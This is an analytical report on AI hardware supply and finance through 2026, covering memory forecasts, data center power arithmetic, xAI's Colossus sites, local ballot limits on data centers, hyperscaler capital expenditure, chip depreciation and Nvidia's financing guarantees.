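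Demand growth is the bigger uncertainty. BNK expects global DRAM production to rise 50% in three years, or about 14% a year. That probably refers to factory capacity, since its figure for 2026 shipments is far higher. If denser chips added another 5% to 10% a year, supply would grow by 20% to 26% a year. SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by about 25% in 2027. A difference of a few percentage points in demand could turn a shortage into a glut, and the forecasts differ by more than that. BNK expects companies to move to smaller models that need less memory, while TrendForce lists power shortages and the chance that Nvidia will lend less to neoclouds as risks to demand.

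There are fewer forecasts for HBM, and the figures in the most precise one appear inconsistent. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that supply will meet about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. It says manufacturers need to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap but will manage only 7.5%. Over two years, those growth rates would leave a shortfall of about 8% rather than 40%, so they probably describe memory as a whole.

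A fall in ordinary memory prices would help AI chipmakers even if HBM stayed scarce. At GF Securities' 2028 price of $8 a gigabyte, the wafer capacity needed for one gigabyte of HBM would produce only $24 to $32 of ordinary memory. At TrendForce's prices, HBM would again bring in at least as much revenue, giving memory makers a reason to move wafers to it.

Wei said in April 2026 that the supply of logic chips wouldn't meet demand until 2027. TSMC has since added the Tainan fab that starts in 2028, which suggests that it expects 3-nanometer wafers to stay scarce for longer. Patel expects ASML, whose machines print the finest layers of both logic and memory chips, to be the main limit by 2030. More fabs would not help without enough of these machines.

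## Checking whether power and buildings are ready in time

Developers can't use chips until they have a site with enough power and cooling to run them. For each batch, a forecaster needs to know how many megawatts the chips will draw and whether such a site will open by the time they arrive.

### From chips to megawatts

A chip's power rating leaves out everything around the chip. Epoch AI adds the rest with three multipliers:

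**site power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE**

The server overhead, which Epoch AI puts at 1.53 for Blackwell racks, covers the main processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the chips. The IT overhead, 1.14, covers switches and other equipment outside the servers. Multiplying the chips' total power by both overheads gives the site's IT power. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power of the whole site divided by its IT power, and most of the difference goes to cooling. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at full load of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

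The next table shows this calculation for 500,000 chips of the two newest Nvidia generations. The B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Lockwood, whose website describes supercomputer hardware. Rubin draws 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. The figure for Rubin's server power, about 3,150 watts per chip, comes from server maker Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a design with cooling for 227 kilowatts per 72-chip rack.

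| Step | 500,000 B300s | 500,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 700 MW | 1,150 MW |
| With the rest of the servers | 1,071 MW | 1,576 MW |
| IT power | 1,221 MW | 1,797 MW |
| Whole site, PUE 1.2 | 1,465 MW | 2,156 MW |
| Whole site, PUE 1.4 | 1,709 MW | 2,516 MW |

The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, so either site would use more electricity than the city. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 Rubins, which would put the Rubin site at 2,170 megawatts, in line with the table. The B300 column may be too high for some buyers, because NVIDIA's eight-chip B300 server draws 1.8 kilowatts per chip, about 15% less than the table assumes. The Rubin site needs about 1.5 times as much power as the B300 site but does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, since one Rubin equals about 8.8 H100e.

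NVIDIA's figure is much lower. It says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, so 500,000 would need 1,250 megawatts, only 9% more than the chips' own rating. That estimate depends on NVIDIA's MaxLPS software, which gives chips the power that others aren't using and runs them more efficiently. With the table's overheads and the PUE of 1.1 that NVIDIA gives for Rubin, each chip would average about 1,450 watts, or 63% of its rating. Running many chips below full speed helps buyers who are short of power, but those short of chips would rather run each one at full speed.

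By the same calculation, the chips Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026 need about 6 gigawatts of power, or roughly five sites the size of New Carlisle.

Estimates of site power go wrong in a few ordinary ways:

- Mixing IT power with site power. New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which is about 1,240 megawatts for the whole site at a PUE of 1.2. Companies that announce a "gigawatt campus" sometimes mean the whole site, and often mean its size years from now.
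- Counting pairs as chips, or chips as pairs. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200s, but people who write "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 B200s.
- Relying on one kind of evidence. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power by counting the cooling units in satellite images. It once got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Its estimates of IT power are now within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

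### What sets the opening date

Much of the work on a data center site can go on at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest job, which is often the grid connection. The utility may have to build transmission lines, a substation or even a power plant, which can take longer than building the data center. The site also needs large transformers to lower the grid's high voltage, and buyers have recently waited two years or more for them.

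On-site gas turbines let a developer start before the grid connection is ready. Sites that begin this way almost always join the grid later, according to Epoch AI. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to run entirely off the grid. Turbines need an air-quality permit, and so do the diesel generators that most data centers keep for backup. These permits are public and are one of the best sources for an outsider.

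Cooling affects the schedule and the size of the grid connection. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air cooling but more water, and water use is a cause of local opposition. For the 500,000 B300s, cutting the PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 saves 244 megawatts, enough to run another 83,000 chips.

Developers have a strong reason to pay for speed. At $43,000 each, 500,000 B300s cost $21.5 billion. Over a five-year life, each month they sit idle wastes about $360 million. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land and utility work cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a year's delay would waste chip value equal to more than a quarter of what this site cost to build.

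### How xAI built Colossus 1 and 2

xAI has built faster than almost anyone. It put Colossus 1 in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, which saved it from constructing a building, and used mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. The dates in the next table are Epoch AI's estimates and could be off by several months. The chip counts for Colossus 2 assume that every chip is a Blackwell worth 2.5 H100e.

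| Date | Site | IT power | H100e | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 280,000 | about 110,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1.1 million | about 440,000 |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1.475 million | about 590,000 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1.82 million | about 730,000 |

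Colossus 1 doubled in less than six months. Colossus 2 had no working chips in early September 2025 but had nearly a gigawatt of IT power about nine months later. The power formula gives 291 megawatts of IT power for 200,000 H100s, within 5% of the estimate for Colossus 1.

Building data centers quickly provoked political opposition. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national campaign against them to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged xAI over pollution and the lack of public oversight.

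### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41, of which 40 went in favor of new limits. The only place to side with data centers was a small town in North Dakota, according to Javaid's NPR report *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot* (2026). Ohio voters alone approved 21 measures, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

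Mother Jones overstated the results by describing nearly all of them as bans or halts to construction. Some were bans, including a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use a lot of water, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Others required public hearings, paused approvals for 180 days or capped a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt cap still shuts out large AI sites, because that much power can run only about 7,000 to 8,500 B300s.

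The votes should have little effect on chips that arrive in 2027. In many cases, state law protects projects that already have approval, and the future sites that Epoch AI tracks have already started construction. The votes would start to matter in 2028, when developers will need sites they haven't yet found. An August poll found that 75% of Americans oppose a data center in their own community, so developers can't assume that other towns will be more welcoming.

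### How fast the largest site is growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year, while its IT power has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

The power trend is based on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the doubling time is 8 to 13 months. Sites now under construction would keep up with the trend into early 2027, but the three due to set records in 2028 have only about half the power it predicts. A line through the planned sites shows power doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because there are only a few such sites and its estimates of their power and opening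 dates are uncertain. Even if IT power does grow more slowly, computing power could keep growing faster than IT power. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100e in early 2028, with half as much power per H100e as Colossus 2 had in mid-2026.

In 2025 Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends since 2019 continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power need of 9 gigawatts. The three figures are still roughly consistent. Two million Rubin chips would need about 8.6 gigawatts, and at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt of IT power, a 9-gigawatt site would hold $167 billion to $195 billion of equipment.

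Such a site would have about 7 gigawatts of IT power. The record would have to double every 17 months to reach that level from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts in three and a half years. That is much slower than the recent pace but a little faster than the planned sites imply. At 20 months per doubling, the largest site in June 2030 would have about 5.3 gigawatts of IT power, three-quarters of the projection. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, and that power was the most likely obstacle because no existing industrial facility uses 9 gigawatts.

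### Training one model at several sites

A developer that can't get 9 gigawatts at one site may get 3 gigawatts at each of three sites. Whether that helps training depends on which chips have to exchange data between sites.

Data parallelism is the easiest method to split between distant sites, because each site holds a full copy of the model and the sites only have to exchange their summed gradients. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, each of two sites would send 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the sites send data while they compute, this needs 100 gigabytes a second, or two 400-gigabit links. If the exchange had to finish in 2 seconds, it would need 20 links. Both figures are small compared with the tens of thousands of links inside a cluster, though each long-distance link costs far more.

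Delay matters more for the other ways of dividing the work. Light in optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, more than a thousand times the delay between two servers in DeepSeek's cluster. Gradients cross between sites once per step, so a few milliseconds don't matter. But if a developer spread the experts of a model like DeepSeek-V3 over two sites that far apart, data would cross twice in each of 61 layers, adding 0.6 seconds to each pass through the model. Each layer therefore has to stay within one site.

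Sites can also train separately for many steps and average their results occasionally. This divides the traffic by the number of steps between exchanges, but the copies drift apart, so the model may learn less from the same compute. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because the model's attempts at problems don't depend on one another. Epoch AI reports that developers seldom join several campuses into one cluster and have demonstrated it only at a scale below the largest runs. Until someone trains a leading model this way, the largest site remains the safer guide to the size of the largest conventional training run.

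### Whether power or chips are the limit

In May 2026, *Chart of the Day* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, called energy a tighter limit than chips, while CNAS concluded that chips had replaced power as the limit that year. The research MUFG listed dates from 2024 and 2025, so it provides little evidence about the change CNAS described.

The companies also disagreed about the bottleneck. Microsoft was still calling energy its main concern in late 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer said it was memory.

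Both companies can be right, because each is limited by what it has already contracted for. Suppose one company has 300,000 chips and power for 200,000, while another has 200,000 chips and power for 300,000. Together they have enough power for all 500,000 chips, but only 400,000 run. The first company would report a shortage of power and the second a shortage of chips. Renting helps close such gaps, as when Anthropic took over SpaceXAI's spare capacity. CNAS adds that a company expecting a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives chip suppliers less reason to expand.

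Evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are the main limit worldwide. If buildings were, uninstalled chips would be piling up, but CoreWeave's installation times fell from months to weeks, and hyperscalers got Rubin running in about a month. CNAS's conclusion depends on American companies also being able to build abroad, and CNAS warns that limits on exports to allies could make powered buildings the constraint again. Developers are already looking beyond North America, whose share of the power in new proposals for giant data centers fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute.

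## Judging whether the spending can last

Suppliers are building factories and power connections for buyers who may later cut their orders. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft buy most of the hardware, so this section starts with their capital expenditure.

### Capital expenditure since 2022

The figures in this table are in billions of dollars. Those up to 2025 come from the companies' own reports, with Microsoft's quarterly figures added up into calendar years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance the companies gave in October 2026.

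| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 41 | 154 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 39 | 76 | about 250 |
| 2025 | 131 | 91 | 72 | 118 | about 412 |
| 2026 (guidance) | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |
| 2027 | "meaningfully more" | to "increase significantly" | no figure yet | no figure yet | about 1,000 (Fitzgerald's estimate) |

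The total didn't rise in 2023, because Amazon cut its spending on warehouses while the others began buying AI chips. It has grown by 60% to 80% a year since then.

The companies count different things:

- Amazon counts its whole business, including warehouses. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%. That $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases, but Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending.
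- Alphabet counts cash purchases, and the vast majority are for technical infrastructure.
- Meta includes repayments on finance leases. It leaves out most of the cost of two large sites in Louisiana and Texas, where it owns a 20% share and will rent the buildings.
- Microsoft counts a finance lease at its full value when the lease begins. Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter to June, of which $5.6 billion was finance leases.

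Nvidia expects spending by the five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, to rise 62%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, a rise of about 45% from the same base. Both rates are below the growth Nvidia forecasts for its own revenue, which it raised from about 70% in August to about 75% since. To grow that fast, Nvidia needs either a larger share of the hyperscalers' budgets or faster growth in spending from its other customers, many of which are neoclouds with much weaker finances.

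### Turning capital expenditure into computing power

Much of this money is not spent on AI chips. Alphabet said that 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Microsoft also puts about two-thirds of its spending into short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. That share was only about half in the quarter to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

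Higher prices also account for part of the spending. In April 2026 Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion during the year and attributed about $25 billion of that to higher component prices, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. That is 13% of the total, but almost all of it falls on equipment, where it is about 20% of the $127 billion planned. Microsoft has since cut its guidance to $170 billion, partly because capacity it had ordered from other companies was late.

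The next table applies these deductions to the midpoint of the four companies' 2026 guidance, assuming all four face the same price rises as Microsoft.

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Guidance for 2026 | $730 billion |
| Remove Amazon's spending outside AWS (35% of $220 billion) | $653 billion |
| Remove land, buildings and power equipment (one-third) | $435 billion |
| Remove price rises (20%) | $348 billion |
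| Remove ordinary servers and their storage (20%, an assumption) | $279 billion |
| Remove networks and the other parts of AI servers (32%) | $190 billion |
| Computing power, at 91 H100e per $1 million | 17 million H100e |

The last step assumes that three-quarters of the money buys B300s, at 58 H100-equivalents per million dollars, and a quarter buys Google's and Amazon's own chips, at about 190. Including Rubin chips would raise the result.

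Chip sales provide a check on the estimate from capital expenditure. The industry sold 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and if quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold a year, it would sell about 29 million in 2026. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's computing power, and the same share of those sales would be about 21 million. The estimate from capital expenditure is somewhat lower, as it should be, because it covers only four companies and leaves out Rubin chips, but an error of 30% either way would not be surprising.

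Chips also take time to install. The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so the last quarter accounts for nearly 30% of the year's spending. If installation takes a quarter, only about 12 million of the 17 million H100e will be running when 2026 ends.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell sites cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to computing equipment and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility work. Its figure for Colossus 2, $58 billion for 1,531 megawatts, gives about the same cost per gigawatt. At 2.44 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt can run about 410,000 B300s.

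| Part | Cost per gigawatt of IT power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, at $43,000 each | $17.6 billion | 46% |
| Other server parts | $3.4 billion | 9% |
| Network | $4.3 billion | 11% |
| Storage, mostly disk | $0.7 billion | 2% |
| Land, building and cooling | $6 billion | 16% |
| Electrical equipment and grid connection | $6 billion | 16% |

The network figure uses Nvidia's 20-to-80 split between networking and compute, and storage is 4% of chip cost. The even split of the last $12 billion is only a rule of thumb.

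A gigawatt of Rubin costs much more, over $50 billion with the building. Nvidia puts its own potential revenue at $40 billion of that. It expects its planned Ohio site for OpenAI to hold about 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 gigawatts and to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Tom's Hardware's *108 milliards de garanties, 200 milliards de revenus espérés* treats this as revenue over the whole 20-year contract, while TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA, garanzie da 100 miliardi per il mega campus di OpenAI* treats it as revenue for each generation of hardware. The second reading fits better because it gives $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, which is consistent with Nvidia's $40 billion figure for Rubin.

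### A break-even test

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. If *E* is the cost of the equipment, *L* its life in years, *B* the cost of the building and *K* the yearly running cost, then with a building that lasts 20 years:

**yearly cost = *E*/*L* + *B*/20 + *K***

Running costs are small by comparison. A gigawatt of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 uses 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.63 billion at $60 each. Assuming another $0.9 billion for staff, repairs and insurance gives *K* = $1.5 billion.

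This avoids a loss but gives investors no return. To pay them a return *r*, the owner has to recover *E* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*)) instead of *E*/*L*, using the formula for mortgage payments, and the building's cost has to be adjusted in the same way. The last column uses a return of 12%.

| Chip life | Yearly cost per gigawatt | With a 12% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10.8 billion | $13.9 billion |
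| 4 years | $8.6 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 5 years | $7.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 6 years | $6.4 billion | $9.4 billion |

Renting a gigawatt of data-center capacity with Blackwell-generation chips costs roughly $10 billion to $13 billion a year. To earn a 12% return, the owner needs the chips to last about three and a half years at $13 billion, or nearly five and a half at $10 billion. An owner who charges $10 billion a year for chips that last only three years loses money even before paying investors. The owner of a Rubin site with $42 billion of equipment would have to charge about $15 billion a year to earn 12% over five years.

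Someone has to pay the rent out of revenue, so the same test applies to the whole industry. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026. That would pay for about 26 gigawatts at $38 billion each. If the chips last five years, the owners would need about $190 billion a year to cover costs, or $270 billion to earn a 12% return. Anthropic is set to pass $100 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026 and OpenAI is on track for $50 billion, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. Anthropic's revenue was recently about 1.7 times its compute bill. At that ratio, the two companies' combined $150 billion would pay for only $88 billion of compute a year.

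If the two labs were the only customers, their revenue would have to triple to give the owners of the 2026 equipment a 12% return. But Google and Meta also use chips for search and advertising, and Microsoft (2026) put its own AI business at $37 billion a year in April, though some of that is rent from OpenAI. The labs' revenue has also grown about fivefold during 2026. However, the equipment bought in 2025 and 2027 has to be paid for too, so revenue has to keep growing for about as long as spending does.

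### How long chips stay useful

Company accounts are weak evidence of how long AI chips last. Alphabet depreciates servers over six years. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five and mentioned the fast pace of AI, while Meta, facing the same market, raised its assumption to five and a half. A longer assumed life also raises reported profit. Two-thirds of the four companies' 2026 spending is about $490 billion, and depreciating that would take $81 billion a year off profits over six years, or $162 billion a year over three.

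Rental contracts are better evidence because customers have committed money to them. In 2026, AI labs signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s. An H100 installed in 2023 would be five or six years old when such a contract ended.

An old chip is also cheap to keep running. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.75 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at $60 a megawatt-hour. Its owner will run it as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep, even if it is far below the $1.40 an hour needed to recover the original cost. A company that borrowed to buy chips can therefore fail even if the chips stay useful for eight years.

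This changes if power becomes scarce again. By the estimates used earlier, Rubin does about 3.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 for each watt of IT power. An owner with no spare power gives up far more income by running H100s instead of newer chips than the H100s cost in electricity, and will replace them as soon as new chips are available. The high value of old chips in 2026 is partly due to the shortage, so a lender would be unwise to assume a six-year life. Five years seems a fair central estimate for now, with three to six as the range to test.

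### Cash, bonds and leases

Hyperscalers paid for the early part of the boom out of profits. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly due to a European fine and stocks of TPUs for sale. It raised far more than that by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

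Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' 2027 spending to exceed their cash by about $163 billion, so their cash would still cover about 86% of it. Companies of this size can borrow the rest, but they would also have to borrow to pay for any dividends and share buybacks. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest sold $218 billion of bonds.

Oracle has less room to borrow. By July 2026 S&P had cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, and Moody's rated it one notch higher, with a negative outlook, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Borrowing has also become more expensive for everyone. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and long-term government bond yields reached levels last seen in 2002, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End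 Review* (2026).

Leases make the spending harder to see. Meta is investing 20% of the $41 billion cost of its Louisiana and Texas sites, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had signed $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun, and $924 billion of future purchase commitments. These commitments are a reason to expect orders to hold up for a few years, but Alphabet would have to keep paying for a while even if its revenue disappointed.

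Neoclouds depend on debt. CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled to $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it paid $640 million of net interest and lost $626 million, according to El Español's *La gran resaca de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). It had about $35.6 billion of debt, so it was paying roughly 7% a year. By October, investors wanted nearly 15% to hold some of its bonds. If CoreWeave had to refinance all its debt at that rate, interest would take about half of its current revenue. It doesn't have to refinance it all soon, but any new site it builds with borrowed money has to earn enough to cover the higher rate.

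### Nvidia's guarantees

Before financing a data center, lenders have usually wanted one reliable customer to commit to most of its capacity, which neoclouds with many small customers can't offer. Nvidia now promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which guarantees lenders a minimum income. In return it takes a share of the rent above that minimum, so it earns from the chips' use as well as their sale, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2* explains. Nvidia also plans financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock and other investment firms that would bring in over $500 billion from outside investors over time, subject to final agreements.

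By the end of October 2026, Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $118 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). The largest, for up to $105 billion, covers nine buildings in Ohio that SB Energy will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI fails to pay, Nvidia generally makes up the difference between a guaranteed value and whatever SB Energy gets by reletting or selling the building. Nvidia can also take over the lease. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia in that case (Avcioglu, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, 2026), but it might not be able to if it is bankrupt.

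The $118 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia's risk today is much smaller. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, with the first starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia had made no payments on any of its guarantees by November, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI ran out of money, and in that case other AI companies would probably also be in trouble and buying fewer chips. Nvidia expects AI labs to provide about a quarter of its business next year, according to Fortune (2026), so its sales could fall just when it had to pay. Critics call the arrangement circular because Nvidia's money helps create demand for its own chips. Nvidia replies that it supports only projects with visible, lasting demand. Colette Kress, its interim chief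 executive, said in November that the company would be more selective and would favor help with land, power and buildings. That makes sense for Nvidia because a site with power would still have value if its tenant failed.

### Gartner's warning

In October 2026 Gartner estimated that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that its owners would have to lower its value in their accounts (IT-Online, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, 2026). Gartner expects $6 trillion of spending from 2027 to 2030, on top of nearly $1 trillion in 2026. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover that spending, pay for its financing and earn 12%, but Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence by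 2030.

The $4.9 trillion gap depends heavily on the 2030 cutoff, because equipment bought that year will earn most of its money later. Spending of $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, then rising by $0.2 trillion a year to $1.8 trillion in 2030, would add up to Gartner's total of $7.5 trillion. On that schedule, if equipment takes two-thirds of the money and lasts five years, and buildings last 20, only $2.7 trillion of depreciation falls before the end of 2030. Running costs add about $0.7 trillion, bringing the total to $3.4 trillion. Gartner's revenue forecast would just cover that, leaving investors with almost nothing. If chips last three years, the cost rises to $4.3 trillion and the owners lose money.

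That is still a poor result for $7.5 trillion, and the owners may do worse. Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to reach companies that own much infrastructure. If the $3.6 trillion is the total before that split, even chips that last five years would lose money. UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030* gives figures that are hard to reconcile with these: $4.4 trillion of AI revenue, with at most 30% going to data centers and chips.

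Gartner's forecast of $66 billion in worldwide spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2027 is also easy to dispute. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026, and the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost at least $19 billion a year to rent. Together the two labs may already be close to Gartner's 2027 figure, unless it leaves out their long-term contracts.

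Other sceptics doubt the demand from ordinary companies. ITPro reports that analysts at Barclays found that businesses spend only 5% of their IT budgets on AI. The analysts thought the strong sales of server makers such as Dell came more from high memory prices than from demand for AI. Such price rises make the boom look larger when it is measured in dollars.

### Is the capacity sold out?

Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, said in October that "we have more compute capacity than we have demand", according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. Two months earlier, Kress had said that Nvidia's computing capacity was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". They disagree partly over what counts as demand. Lovelock pointed out that companies give away much of their computing power in free services, and free users keep chips just as busy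 as paying ones. But free users accounted for little of Anthropic's recent growth in compute, and old chips have kept their rental value.

Cloud revenue supports the companies' case for the spending. Google Cloud's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, although TPU sales contributed. Amazon thinks AWS can grow more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028.

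The defenders also point to firm contracts, which Nvidia puts at over $2 trillion across the cloud industry. Their value depends on who signed them. Microsoft's backlog of signed business grew 84% in the year to June, to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had accounted for none of the previous year's backlog of about $368 billion, 25% growth would have brought the rest to only $460 billion. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least $218 billion of the current total, or nearly a third. Microsoft says that all the growth in the latest quarter came from customers other than the leading model developers, which is a better sign. When CoreWeave's shares fell by up to 17% in a day in October, its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that its contracts were more than enough to support its debts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*.

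The evidence for 2026 supports the companies' view of present demand. Gartner's argument is about 2028 to 2030, and the contracts signed so far can't settle it, because the labs can honor them only if their revenue keeps rising or they keep raising money from investors.

### The November sell-off

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, its worst day in 19 months, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion of value. An index of chip stocks fell more than 12%, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*. The midterm elections triggered the fall because investors feared that Democrats in Congress and in governors' offices would slow data center construction. Shares fell again in mid-November, after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and were recovering by early December, according to Digital Journal's *Tech firms extend rally as AI trade picks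 up pace* (2026).

Neither shock had much to do with whether AI earns a return. Limits on new sites would even help the owners of existing ones, who could charge more. But share prices affect how much companies can build, because some pay for chips by selling shares. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that paying for equipment that way "only works in a euphoric market".

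### The telecom bust

The usual comparison is with the late 1990s, when American phone companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber. They expected internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Most of the new fiber carried nothing. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lost much of the money they had lent customers to buy their products.

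Nvidia's guarantees resemble that lending, and the neoclouds resemble the weaker phone companies. The main difference is that customers are using the capacity already built, as the analyst Nicholas Mersch noted in March 2026. The largest buyers also earn big profits from other businesses.

The AI boom is more exposed than the fiber boom in one way. Fiber laid in 1999 still worked ten years later, and new owners bought it cheaply and used it, but chips bought in 2026 will be nearly worthless after ten years. After a bust, the lasting assets would be the buildings and power connections, which make up about a third of the cost.

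### Signs that orders are about to fall

Revenue falls late in a downturn, since it records orders that buyers placed months earlier. Other figures should move sooner:

- **Customers pay more slowly.** Tunguz (2026) calculates that Nvidia's customers took 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45. They owed it $63 billion, about $16 billion more than they would have at the old pace. This is the clearest warning so far, though Nvidia may simply be offering easier terms to win business.
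- **Weak borrowers lose access to credit.** CoreWeave's bond yields had already reached this point in October. If they stay near 15%, neoclouds will probably cut orders before hyperscalers do.
- **Hyperscalers cut guidance and don't blame suppliers.** Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October was for late deliveries.
- **A lab gives up capacity.** Anthropic's short-notice contract with SpaceXAI is the one to watch. Ending it would mean little if cheaper capacity had arrived, and a lot if Anthropic didn't replace it.
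- **Companies shorten the lives of their chips or write them down.** Amazon's change in 2025 was a small example.
- **Nvidia pays out on a guarantee.** This would come late, and the Ohio guarantees can't trigger before fiscal 2029.
- **Nvidia's inventory and supply commitments grow faster than its sales forecast.** Its commitments for fiscal 2028 roughly match the forecast now, so a cut in orders would leave it with parts it had promised to buy.

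## Turning hardware supply into a forecast of AI progress

Forecasting AI capability from chip supply requires estimating how much of the new computing power the leading developers will get and how much it will improve their models. Supply commitments and construction schedules make the first estimate fairly reliable up to 2027. People disagree far more about the second, mainly because they disagree about whether researchers can keep finding better training methods without ever more chips to test them on.

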